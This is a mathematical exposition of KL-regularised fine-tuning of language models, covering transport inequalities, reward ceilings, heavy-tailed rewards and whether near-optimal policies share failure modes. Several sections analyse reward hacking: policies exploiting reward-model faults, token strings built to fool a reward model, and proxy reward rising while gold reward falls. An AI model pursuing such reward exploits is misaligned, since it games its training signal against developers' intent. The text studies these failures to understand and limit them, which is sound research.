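For a fixed reward, reference policy and penalty λ, a policy's shortfall ε equals λ·KL(π‖π_λ), so the shortfall determines the policy's divergence from the optimal policy π_λ. The divergence alone does not show how differently the two policies behave, but transport inequalities use it to limit how far the average of any quantity, such as response length or the frequency of refusals, can differ between them. The same inequalities limit how much reward any method can gain at a given divergence from the reference policy.

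### From nats to averages

The derivation starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. It expresses KL(P‖Q) as the largest value, over all functions h, of

E_P[h] − log E_Q[exp(h)].

The shortfall identity is a version of this formula. If h = r/λ and Q is the reference policy π0, the second term is log Z, and the identity shows that E_P[r]/λ − log Z is at most KL(P‖π0).

To bound the average of some quantity f, set h = t·(f − E_Q[f]) for a positive number t. The formula then gives

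t·(E_P[f] − E_Q[f]) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[exp(t·(f − E_Q[f]))].

The last term depends on the tails of f under Q. The quantity f is sub-Gaussian with variance σ² if this term is at most t²σ²/2 for every t, positive or negative. (For a normal distribution it equals t²σ²/2.) Dividing by t gives

E_P[f] − E_Q[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q)/t + tσ²/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·KL(P‖Q))/σ. Substituting this value, and repeating the argument with −f, gives the basic transport inequality:

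|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ √(2σ²·KL(P‖Q)).

A divergence of half a nat can therefore move the average by at most σ, and 2 nats by at most 2σ.

Any quantity between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with variance 1/4, a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. If f is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, its average is the event's probability. The inequality then becomes Pinsker's inequality,

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2),

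where the total variation TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

For best-of-N, the total variation from the reference is 0.47 at N = 4 and 0.945 at N = 100, according to a formula from Mroueh that is exact when ties are negligible. Pinsker's inequality gives upper bounds of 0.56 and 1.34. Total variation can't exceed 1, so the second bound is useless, as is any bound from Pinsker's inequality when the KL divergence is 2 nats or more. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), is tighter above about 1.6 nats and always stays below 1. At N = 100 it gives 0.986.

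The word "transport" comes from a related measure, the Wasserstein distance. Given a distance between responses, the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. It also equals the largest difference between the averages of f under P and Q, over all functions f whose values at any two responses differ by no more than the distance between those responses. If every such function is sub-Gaussian with variance σ² under Q, the basic inequality applies to each of them, so the Wasserstein distance is at most √(2σ²·KL(P‖Q)). Total variation is the special case in which any two different responses are at distance 1, so a paraphrase is as far from the original as an unrelated response is. A distance based on meaning would place the paraphrase close to the original.

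### A ceiling on the reward gain

Mroueh applies the inequality with the reference policy as Q and the reward as f. If the reward is sub-Gaussian with variance σ² under the reference, every policy with a finite divergence satisfies

E_π[r] − E_π0[r] ≤ √(2σ²·KL(π‖π0)).

The proof holds however a developer obtains the policy, so no algorithm can exceed this bound. It also explains why experiments, including those of Gao and colleagues, had found gains that grew roughly as the square root of the divergence.

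The exact frontier can rise above √(2·Var(r)·KL), as it does in the three-response example. This does not contradict the ceiling, because the ceiling uses the σ² from the definition of sub-Gaussian, which can be larger than the ordinary variance. In that example the ordinary variance is 0.0318, but the smallest σ² that satisfies the definition is 0.0915. If we knew only that the rewards lie between 0.016 and 0.820, we would have to use Hoeffding's lemma, which gives σ² = 0.1616.

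| KL from π0 (nats) | Gain on the frontier | √(2·Var(r)·KL) | Ceiling with σ² = 0.0915 | Ceiling from the range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.039 | 0.066 | 0.088 |
| 0.141 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.161 | 0.213 |
| 0.933 | 0.378 | 0.244 | 0.413 | 0.549 |
| 2.910 | 0.727 | 0.430 | 0.730 | 0.970 |

With the smallest possible σ², the ceiling touches the frontier at about 2.6 nats and lies above it elsewhere. For a normally distributed reward, the two coincide at every budget.

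Bounded rewards always have such a ceiling, but Mroueh considers boundedness an unrealistic assumption, since the last layer of a typical reward model can output any number. Texts of limited length do have a highest score, but it may be so far above the usual scores that a ceiling based on the range has no practical use.

For best-of-N, the upper bound is √(2σ²·(log N − (N−1)/N)), slightly tighter than the classical bound √(2σ²·log N) on the expected maximum of N sub-Gaussian variables. With a standard normal reward and N = 100, the new bound is 2.69, the classical bound is 3.03, and the true expected maximum is 2.51.

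The ceiling also holds for averages over prompts. If σ² varies between prompts, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a ceiling of √(2·(average σ²)·(average KL)) on the average gain. The earlier pair of prompts had standard deviations of 1 and 3, so their average variance is 5. At an average of 2.5 nats the ceiling is 5, which equals the gain from using a single λ.

Rewards with a heavier upper tail have a higher ceiling. Mroueh treats sub-gamma rewards, for which the bound t²σ²/2 in the definition becomes t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c. The ceiling is then

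√(2σ²·KL(π‖π0)) + c·KL(π‖π0),

so at large budgets it grows in proportion to the divergence. An exponentially distributed reward with mean 1 has σ² = 1 and c = 1. At 3.62 nats, the divergence of best-of-100, its frontier allows a gain of 5.48 and the ceiling is 6.30. A normal reward with the same variance could gain only 2.69. Mroueh suggests that developers could raise the ceiling by starting from a reference policy whose rewards have such a tail. That would help only if the high scores in the tail were deserved.

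Information about the fine-tuned policy can lower the ceiling. Suppose the reward is also sub-Gaussian under π, with variance σ_π². For any order α between 0 and 1, Mroueh proves that the gain is at most

√( 2·((1−α)·σ_π² + α·σ²)·D_α(π‖π0)/α ),

where D_α is the Rényi divergence. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL ceiling. As α approaches 0, it becomes √(2σ_π²·KL(π0‖π)), which can be lower if fine-tuning has made the rewards less spread out. For example, let the reward be standard normal under the reference and normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 under the new policy. The gain is 2, the KL ceiling is 2.15 and the ceiling at α near 0 is 2.10. The improvement is small here, and for best-of-100 there is none, because KL(π0‖π) is 94 nats.

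These ceilings all apply to the proxy, the reward the developer optimises. If the gold reward differs from the proxy by at most d on every response, the gains in the two rewards differ by at most 2d times the total variation distance between π and π0. For best-of-100, this bound is 1.89d. Mroueh uses the same argument to derive an upper bound on the gold reward of best-of-N.

### Rewards with heavy tails

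The Donsker–Varadhan argument fails when the reward's upper tail is so heavy that E_Q[exp(t·f)] is infinite for every positive t. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study rewards for which the probability of exceeding x is at most a constant multiple of exp(−(x/K)^θ), where K is a scale. A sub-Gaussian reward has θ = 2 and an exponential tail has θ = 1. When θ is below 1, the tail can be heavy enough that the expected reward is unbounded under any positive KL budget.

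One of their examples, restated in terms of best-of-N, shows why. Consider a policy that runs best-of-N with probability 1/log N and otherwise returns an ordinary response from the reference. Best-of-N has a divergence of at most log N, so by convexity this policy has a divergence of at most 1 nat, however large N is. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is exp(−√x), so that θ = 1/2. The policy gains about 15 with N = 1 million and 29 with N = 1 trillion, and the gain grows without limit as N increases. This change in the probability of rare responses has little effect on the KL divergence.

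Rényi divergences of order above 1 do register it. At order 2, the same policy is 7.9 nats from the reference with N = 1 million and 20.3 with N = 1 trillion. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any order α above 1, the gain is at most

C·( 2^(1/θ)·[D_α(π‖π0) + c]^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C measures the scale of the reward's tails and c depends only on α and θ. A fixed Rényi budget therefore guarantees a finite gain even when a KL budget does not. The bound is very loose for small moves, since it does not shrink to zero with the divergence. With θ = 1/2 and α = 2, it is at least 8.9·C for a policy identical to the reference, whose gain is zero.

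For any fixed N, best-of-N alone can raise the reward only by a bounded amount, because its Rényi divergence never exceeds log N. Zhang and colleagues show that its reward grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ), up to constants. In the example with θ = 1/2, best-of-100 raises the reward by about 26.5.

They also tested Rényi penalties in training. Common reward models seem to have fairly light tails on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used a stronger reward model, not used in training, as the gold reward. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then fell sharply as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. In a second experiment, they trained a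 policy to find token sequences that fool a reward model. Under the KL penalty, the proxy reward again rose while the gold reward fell.

The penalty weight was 1 for every order. A Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders penalised the same change in the policy at least as heavily. Some of the stability may therefore come from a stronger penalty, and comparing policies at equal KL would help separate this effect from that of the order itself.

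### Measuring from the optimum

Yang and colleagues prove a result that works outwards from the optimal policy. Let π_λ be the best policy for a budget Δ. If another policy π stays within the budget and its expected reward is within e of the best, then

KL(π‖π_λ) ≤ e/λ.

The shortfall identity gives a short proof. Relative to π_λ, the policy π loses e in reward but saves λ for each nat of the budget that it leaves unused. Its shortfall is therefore e − λ·(Δ − KL(π‖π0)), and dividing by λ gives

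KL(π‖π_λ) = e/λ − (Δ − KL(π‖π0)).

The term in brackets is the unused budget. It cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives the inequality, which is an equality when the policy uses the whole budget.

The transport inequality, with π_λ as Q, converts this into limits on behaviour:

TV(π, π_λ) ≤ √(e/(2λ))

|E_π[f] − E_πλ[f]| ≤ σ_f·√(2e/λ).

Here σ_f² is the sub-Gaussian variance of f under the tilted policy, which may differ from its variance under the reference policy. If f lies in an interval of width R, we can take σ_f = R/2.

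| Reward gap e | λ | KL from the optimum, at most | Total variation, at most | Shift in an average, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 nats | 0.16 | 0.32 σ_f |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 nats | 0.50 | 1.0 σ_f |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 nats | 0.997 | 3.2 σ_f |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 nats | 0.50 | 1.0 σ_f |

Suppose the optimal policy's response lengths are roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. With a reward gap of 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a policy's average length can differ from the optimal policy's by up to 100 tokens. At λ = 0.01, it can differ by up to 316 tokens, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound on total variation rules out almost nothing.

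The guarantee thus weakens as optimisation gets stronger. λ is the slope of the frontier, so when λ is low, the frontier is nearly flat and large changes in the policy reduce the reward only slightly. The bounds allow such changes, and they are also possible in practice. Suppose the reward ignores spelling and the optimal policy uses British spelling in 32% of its responses. A policy that raises this to 80% and changes nothing else is 0.49 nats from the optimum, and at λ = 0.1 its shortfall is only 0.049. If the optimal policy uses British spelling 1% of the time and λ is 0.01, a policy that always uses it has a shortfall of 0.046.

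When the penalty is strong, near-optimal policies are close to the optimal one largely because the optimum has hardly moved from the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma limits the reference policy's shortfall to 1/(8λ). At λ = 1 this is 0.125, so even a model with no fine-tuning is within 0.125 nats of the optimum.

Whether a gap of 0.05 is small depends on the scale of the reward, so it helps to express the gap as a share s of the highest possible gain. For a normally distributed reward, λ equals that gain divided by 2Δ, and the bound becomes

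KL(π‖π_λ) ≤ 2sΔ.

A policy that falls 5% short may then be 0.5 nats from the optimum at a budget of 5 nats, 1 nat at a budget of 10, and 5 nats at a budget of 50. For other rewards, the bound is at least sΔ, because the frontier is concave and its slope at Δ cannot exceed the average gain per nat up to that point. As the budget grows, the highest possible gain rises and the slope falls, so the same percentage shortfall allows a larger divergence from the optimum.

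The limits are fairly accurate for best-of-100 with a normal reward. Its expected reward is 6.7% below the frontier at its divergence of 3.62 nats, so it is 0.49 nats from the tilted policy with the same divergence. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation between the two policies to 0.49, and direct calculation gives 0.41. A method that achieves 93% of the possible gain can therefore give some set of responses 41 percentage points more probability than the optimal policy does.

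For the models in Apple's tests, the guarantee is much weaker. On BeaverTails, best-of-10,000 came within 0.042 of the highest gain on the estimated frontier, which the tilted policy reached at λ = 0.01. Its divergence from the reference model was also at least 0.93 nats lower than that policy's, so by these estimates it was within 3.3 nats of the tilted policy. This limits the total variation between them only to 0.98. The true frontier is probably higher at this end, which would weaken the limit further. The best GRPO run was at least 22 nats from the tilted policy with λ = 0.02, which is much too far to give a useful limit.

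The identity behind these results also covers agents that take a series of actions in an uncertain environment. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, uses a version in which the shortfall is λ times the KL divergence between whole sequences of states and actions, with less weight on later steps. Liu then works out how many samples an algorithm needs to reach a shortfall of ε in problems with finitely many states and actions. Up to logarithmic factors, and for small enough ε, the number is proportional to

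1/(ε·max(ε, λ)).

A policy is within k nats of the optimal one, where k is less than 1, only if its objective is within kλ of the maximum. With a weaker penalty (a smaller λ), a policy with nearly the maximum objective can therefore differ more from the optimal one. The number of samples needed to come within k nats is proportional to 1/(kλ²), so lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 requires about 100 times as many.

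### Two near-optimal policies

Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so two policies that are each close to the optimum must be close to each other. If their reward gaps are e₁ and e₂, then

TV(π₁, π₂) ≤ √(e₁/(2λ)) + √(e₂/(2λ)).

At λ = 0.1, two policies with gaps of 0.005 are each within 0.16 of the optimum, so they are within 0.32 of each other. If both gaps are 0.05, the limit on the distance between the policies is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which any two policies satisfy. The two limits also add for the average of a quantity f.

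Two policies can both be close to the optimal policy but far from each other, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose we split the responses into two sets, each with half of the optimal policy's probability, and define one policy on each set that keeps the optimal policy's relative probabilities. Each policy has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats, from the optimal policy, so at λ = 0.1 each has a shortfall of 0.069. Because the policies share no responses, the KL divergence between them is infinite in both directions.

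No pair of policies can avoid each other completely at a lower average shortfall. Let m be the policy that chooses between π₁ and π₂ with a coin flip. Splitting each log-ratio at m gives

½·KL(π₁‖π_λ) + ½·KL(π₂‖π_λ) = ½·KL(π₁‖m) + ½·KL(π₂‖m) + KL(m‖π_λ).

If π₁ and π₂ share no response, then m gives each response half the probability it has under the policy that produces it. The first two terms on the right then add up to log 2, and the last is never negative, so the average shortfall is at least λ·log 2. Two policies with a smaller average shortfall must therefore share at least one response. This threshold is 0.069 at λ = 0.1 and 0.0069 at λ = 0.01.

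Two near-optimal policies can still have little overlap. If the optimal policy uses British spelling in half of its responses, one near-optimal policy could use it in 95% and another in 5%. At λ = 0.1, each of these two has a shortfall of 0.049, and the total variation distance between them is 0.9.

### One direction, averaged over prompts

The shortfall determines KL(π‖π_λ), which only lightly penalises a policy for omitting outputs that the optimal policy would produce. At λ = 0.01, a policy that drops outputs carrying 90% of the optimal policy's probability, and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, has a shortfall of 0.023. A near-optimal policy may therefore be much less varied than the optimal one. Minimising KL(π_λ‖π) would discourage such omissions, but Korbak and colleagues point out that this is a different objective from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

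A reward gap averaged over many prompts limits only the average divergence. An average of 0.5 nats could mean 0.5 nats on every prompt, or 50 nats on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. Yang and colleagues avoid this by requiring the reward gap to be small on each prompt, but developers seldom know the best possible reward for each one. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) bounds total variation on each prompt and then averages over prompts. Because the square root is concave, the average total variation is at most √(average KL/2), but this average can also hide a large difference on a few prompts.

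The proof in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation* bounds the divergence from the tilted policy at each token and adds up these bounds, so the guarantee for a whole response weakens as the response gets longer. A bound of 0.0025 nats per token allows 0.5 nats over 200 tokens and 5 nats over 2,000.

### When the reward or the reference differs

If two developers start from different reference policies and tilt them by the same reward with the same λ, the log-ratio between their optimal policies is log(π0/π0′) plus a constant for each prompt, so differences that don't affect the reward remain in full. In the earlier distillation example, the student's reference used British spelling 50% of the time and the teacher's used it 99%. The optimal policies would keep these percentages, however strong the tilt.

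Different reward models can separate the optima much further. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a developer who optimises a reward r when the true reward is h. They prove that the shortfall of the resulting tilted policy, measured by h, is at most

C·Var_ρ(h − r)/(2λ).

Here ρ is any distribution that gives positive probability to every response the reference can produce. C is the largest ratio between ρ and any tilted policy whose reward lies between r and h. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a similar bound that uses the mean squared error under one of these intermediate policies.

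Dividing the shortfall by λ gives the divergence between the two optimal policies, so a given error in the reward produces a divergence proportional to 1/λ². If h − r is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 under all the intermediate policies, the divergence is exactly 0.1²/(2λ²), which is 0.5 nats at λ = 0.1 and 50 nats at λ = 0.01. The optimal policies for two slightly different rewards can therefore be much further apart than two imperfect policies trained on the same reward.

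The error has to be small under the intermediate policies, and checking it on the reference's responses can be badly misleading. In a simple model by Dandapanthula and colleagues, good responses have a true reward of 0 and bad ones have −1, but the reward model overrates the bad ones. If it gives them +1 and the reference produces them once in 1,000 responses, then at λ = 0.1 the policy tilted by the faulty reward gives a bad response 96% of the time and is 16 nats from the policy tilted by the true reward. The variance of the error under the reference is only 0.004, which would suggest a divergence of 0.2 nats between the two policies.

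Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the effect of a reward error measured under the reference. The difference in gold reward between two optimal policies is at most the product of a constant, the standard deviation of the gold reward, and the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards. For rewards between −B and B, the worst-case constant is exp(2B/λ)/λ, which is about 4.9 billion when B = 1 and λ = 0.1. They also prove that when n independently trained reward models are averaged, the gap between the expected gold reward and that of the optimum for the average reward model shrinks as 1/√n. Any error that the reward models share remains in that optimum.

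To find errors in the reward model, Dandapanthula and colleagues instead collect human labels on responses from a distribution chosen to cover the optimal policies for all rewards within a set distance of the current reward model. In their simple model with a large number K of different bad responses, this finds all the overrated ones with roughly K·log K labels. Sampling from the reference policy would take hundreds of times as many labels if it produces a bad response once in 1,000 times.

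## Does closeness to the optimum force the same failures?

A failure mode is a describable kind of bad response, such as one that cites a source that does not exist. Suppose the tilted policy π_λ fails in this way with probability q, and another policy π does so with probability p. If we label each response only as a failure or not, we discard everything else about it. By the data processing inequality, the labels can't diverge more than the responses do, so

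kl(p‖q) ≤ KL(π‖π_λ) = ε/λ,

where kl is the divergence between two distributions with only two outcomes:

kl(p‖q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The bound also holds when p, q and the divergence are averages over prompts, because KL divergence is convex.

### Common failures and rare ones

The table gives the range of p that the bound allows at three distances from the optimal policy. With λ = 0.1, these distances correspond to shortfalls of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

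| Failure rate of the optimal policy (q) | Within 0.01 nats | Within 0.1 nats | Within 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43–57% | 28–72% | 0–100% |
| 10% | 6.0–14.5% | 0.1–26% | 0–69% |
| 1% | 0.0–2.7% | 0–8% | 0–36% |
| 0.01% | 0–0.38% | 0–2.3% | 0–16% |

If the optimal policy fails half the time, every policy within 0.1 nats of it fails at least 28% of the time. Any two such policies therefore share the failure mode, but they may fail on different prompts. If the optimal policy fails once in 10,000 responses, a policy at the same distance may never fail, or it may fail 2.3% of the time, which is over 200 times as often.

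Making the failure even rarer under the optimal policy only slightly reduces how often a nearby policy can fail. If the optimal policy fails once in 100 million times, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can still fail 0.8% of the time. The divergence depends on the logarithm of p/q, where p is the nearby policy's failure rate and q is the optimal policy's, so for a given p it grows only slowly as q shrinks.

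These limits are exact because a policy can reach them by changing only the total probability of failures, keeping the optimal policy's proportions among the failures and among the other responses. But the 0.1 nats must cover all of the policy's differences from the optimal policy. If 100 separate failure modes each have a rate of 0.01% under the optimal policy, their combined rate is 1% under that policy and at most 8% under the other, so they can't all rise to 2.3%.

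### The price of removing a failure

Suppose a developer takes the optimal policy, removes every response that fails, and keeps the proportions of the rest. Each remaining response becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely, so the new policy is log(1/(1 − q)) nats from the optimal one. By the shortfall identity, the penalised objective falls by exactly

λ·log(1/(1 − q)).

No policy that avoids the failure completely can do better, because kl(0‖q) is also log(1/(1 − q)). For a rare failure, the shortfall from the optimum is about λq. With λ = 0.1, removing a failure leaves a shortfall of 0.069 if q is 50%, 0.0105 if it is 10%, and 0.001 if it is 1%. The failing responses' rewards affect the shortfall only through q, which already includes the tilt's effect on how common those responses are.

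A developer who can recognise the failure can remove it by drawing responses from the optimal policy until one passes. At a failure rate of q = 1%, this takes 1.01 draws per answer on average. An imperfect detector lowers the objective more, mainly because it rejects some good responses. If it catches 90% of failures but also rejects 5% of good responses, it accepts 94.15% of responses and reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.11%. At λ = 0.1, the objective falls by 0.1·log(1/0.9415), or 0.006, about six times the reduction with a perfect detector.

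The reward can't serve as the detector if failing responses score the same as good ones, because any threshold on the reward would accept both or reject both.

### Methods that use only the reward

Best-of-N, soft best-of-N and the tilted policy have more in common than the divergence bound requires. Gui and colleagues place best-of-N and the tilted policy in a class of policies that multiply the reference probability of each response by a function of its reward:

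π(y|x) ∝ f(r(x, y))·π0(y|x).

For best-of-N, f(r) is the reward's percentile raised to the power N − 1, and for the tilted policy it is exp(r/λ). Soft best-of-N also belongs to the class, because the normalising term in Aminian and colleagues' formula, though complicated, depends on the response only through its reward.

Two responses with the same reward get the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities stay as they were under the reference policy. Let φ(s) be the reference policy's failure rate among responses with reward s. Any policy in the class then has the failure rate

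p = E_π[φ(r)].

At each reward level, all three methods fail exactly as often as the reference policy does. They can differ only in how often they return responses from each level.

Suppose 2% of the reference policy's responses cite a nonexistent source, and that this rate is the same at every reward level. Then best-of-N, soft best-of-N and the tilted policy will also cite nonexistent sources in 2% of their responses, whatever N and λ are. The divergence bound could not guarantee equal rates for such a rare failure, but here the rates are equal even if the policies are far apart.

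The methods can still differ in how often they produce failures that receive high rewards. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards, 6.8% of the tilted policy's responses had a reward above 4, compared with 0.3% for best-of-100 with the same average reward. If the responses that exploit a fault in the reward model are exactly those with a reward above 4, the tilted policy exploits it over 20 times as often. Best-of-N fails at most N times as often as the reference policy, so if the reference fails once in a million responses, best-of-100 fails at most once in 10,000. With the same reference, a tilted policy with λ = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1 could fail up to 2.2% of the time.

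Changing the proportions within a reward level adds divergence without increasing reward, so the optimal policy leaves them unchanged. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this from the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the total into the divergence between the distributions of reward and the average divergence within reward levels. The second part is zero for the optimal policy.

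Policies trained by reinforcement learning need not do this. Suppose a reference policy answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tilting keeps A three times as common as B. If a policy with one adjustable score per response instead follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, without a penalty, common responses gain faster, and A is 24 times as common as B by the time accuracy reaches 99%. If only style B involves made-up sources, this training cuts that failure from 10% of responses to 4%, whereas tilting to the same accuracy raises it to 25%. If only style A involves them, training raises the failure from 30% to 95%, compared with 74% for tilting.

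*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the expected-reward objective, which a KL penalty only counteracts. In the example, training with a penalty would restore the three-to-one ratio if it fully converged, but developers usually stop earlier. A network also uses the same weights for all responses, so making one response more likely can make similar ones more likely, whatever their rewards.

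### When the reward is wrong

So far the failure could be anything, including something the reward was never meant to measure. An important case is a failure that the reward itself encourages. Let r be the proxy reward, g the gold reward (the true quality of a response) and δ = r − g the error. Write π_g for the policy tilted by the gold reward with the same λ, and Z_g for its normalising constant. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, compared with π_g, the policy tilted by the proxy loses this much gold reward:

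Cov_π0( g, (exp(g/λ)/Z_g)·(1 − exp(δ/λ)/E_πg[exp(δ/λ)]) ).

If the error is the same for every response, the last bracket is zero and using the proxy causes no loss. Otherwise, using the proxy multiplies each response's probability under π_g by a factor proportional to exp(δ/λ), so the effect of errors grows exponentially as λ falls.

In the earlier example with three responses, the proxy reward for the third response was 0.820, but its gold reward was 0. At λ = 0.25, exp(δ/λ) is 27 for that response and 1 for the others. This raises its probability from 4% under π_g to 53%, and the average gold reward falls from 0.062 to 0.030. At λ = 0.1, the factor is about 3,600, and the average gold reward falls from 0.093 to 0.001.

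The formula compares policies that have the same λ but may have different divergences from the reference, so the loss can be negative. For example, if the proxy is twice the gold reward, tilting by the proxy has the same effect as halving λ, and the gold reward rises.

Mroueh bounds the gap between the two rewards in another way. After shifting the error so that it averages zero under the reference policy, the gain in gold reward is below the gain in proxy reward by at least

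λ·log E_πg[exp(δ/λ)].

At λ = 0.25, this guarantees a gap of at least 0.137 in the example. The actual gap is 0.393, because the proxy reward rises by 0.378 while the gold reward falls slightly.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues trace some of the error to how developers train reward models. People's choices record which response they prefer but not by how much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the higher-scoring response 99.3% of the time when the scores differ by 5, and 99.995% of the time when they differ by 10. These rates are hard to distinguish with a limited number of comparisons, but the two score differences lead to very different tilted policies.

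Policies close to the optimum also show the effects of such errors. If the policy tilted by the proxy exploits a fault in 90% of its responses, any policy within 0.1 nats of it exploits the fault in at least 74%. If the gold reward lies between 0 and 1, the transport inequality implies that the two policies' average gold rewards differ by at most 0.22. So if the optimal policy for a faulty reward is bad enough, optimising that reward better can't produce a good policy.

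### Errors with heavy tails

When the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail, even a tiny KL budget allows unlimited gains in it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the gold reward need not rise with the proxy. If the gold reward has a light tail, a small divergence keeps its average close to the reference policy's, however high the proxy reward goes.

Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of responses above it to c/t, for some constant c. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a proxy reward above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1, and that c is 10. With t = 10,000, one response in 1,000 scores above the threshold, and the average proxy reward rises by about 15 at a divergence of 0.02 nats. With t = 1 million, the gain is still about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the huge scores are all errors,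 this gain comes from failures. Their rate rises from one in 10^18 responses under the reference policy to one in 100,000, with little effect on the KL divergence.

For language models, the policy in the proof reweights responses by reward alone, so restricting the reweighting to depend only on reward does not prevent this failure. However, Zhang and colleagues showed that unlimited gains are impossible under either best-of-N with a fixed N or a limit on Rényi divergence of order above 1.

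Kwa and colleagues also prove that the gold reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero if the error has a light tail and is independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no maximum. Because exp(r/λ) is the product of exp(g/λ) and exp(δ/λ), when g and δ are independent the tilt changes the distribution of gold rewards as if there were no error. But some of the divergence goes into raising the error instead of the gold reward. If g and δ are both standard normal, a budget of 2 nats raises the gold reward by 1.41, compared with 2 for a perfect reward model.

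Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the gold reward is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of gold reward. The error has variance 4 when the gold reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The highest proxy scores then nearly all come from errors on mediocre responses. (Kwa and colleagues say that the average gold reward tends to 0 among responses with ever higher proxy scores. It actually tends to 1, the top of the range where errors occur, but it still doesn't grow without limit.)

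They also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for strings that it would wrongly score highly. A policy that returned the best of these 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from Llama 2 but gain only about 0.02 in reward, so this attack uses divergence very inefficiently. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward can still have errors that depend on quality. They suspect that such dependence explains why other researchers have seen the gold reward fall during optimisation.

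### Errors that reward models share

A common defence is to average several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²·( 1/J + (J − 1)·ρ/J ).

With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5σ². Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that if the average error is sub-Gaussian with variance v, the ensemble overrates the response it selects in best-of-N by at most √(2v·log N) on average. With N = 100 and σ = 1, this bound is 3.03 for one model, 2.35 for five and 2.15 for infinitely many. The selected response's gold reward is lower than that of the best of the N responses by at most twice these amounts.

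Developers can't find the shared error by checking where the models disagree. If every model overrates confident answers by one point, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Developers need an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answers. A single stronger model is a poor substitute, because its noise looks like an error that all the others share. Two outside measures with independent errors avoid this problem.

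Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models can differ widely and still share faults. For each of three tasks, they trained 25 reward models of each size, from five pretraining runs that differed only in random seed. Models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, but on the two tasks with human preference data, two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. Averaging across pretraining runs made the reward more robust, but some faults remained in every model. For instance, optimising for factual accuracy made summaries too short, and optimising for helpfulness led to overuse of formulaic answer formats.

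*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit in training. The reward rose more smoothly with several models as evaluators than with one, but eventually accuracy on school mathematics problems fell while the reward kept rising. Policies trained on different reward models can therefore share a failure even if they are far apart in KL divergence.

### When good policies fail differently

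Policies that are optimal for different problems can fail at very different rates even though none has any shortfall. Suppose two reward models agree except that the second scores a certain failure 0.5 points lower. At λ = 0.1, this divides the odds of the failure by exp(5), or about 148. If the optimal policy for the first model fails half the time, the optimal policy for the second fails about 0.7% of the time.

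When the reward is the same but the reference policies differ, the optimal policies keep any difference in failure rates that does not affect the reward, as they did with spelling in the earlier example.

The KL budget affects how often a policy produces failures that the reward favours. If the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, the optimal policies for budgets of 2 and 8 nats have average rewards 2 and 4 standard deviations above the reference average. If the failures are exactly the responses with rewards more than 4 standard deviations above the reference average, the first policy fails 2.3% of the time and the second 50%.

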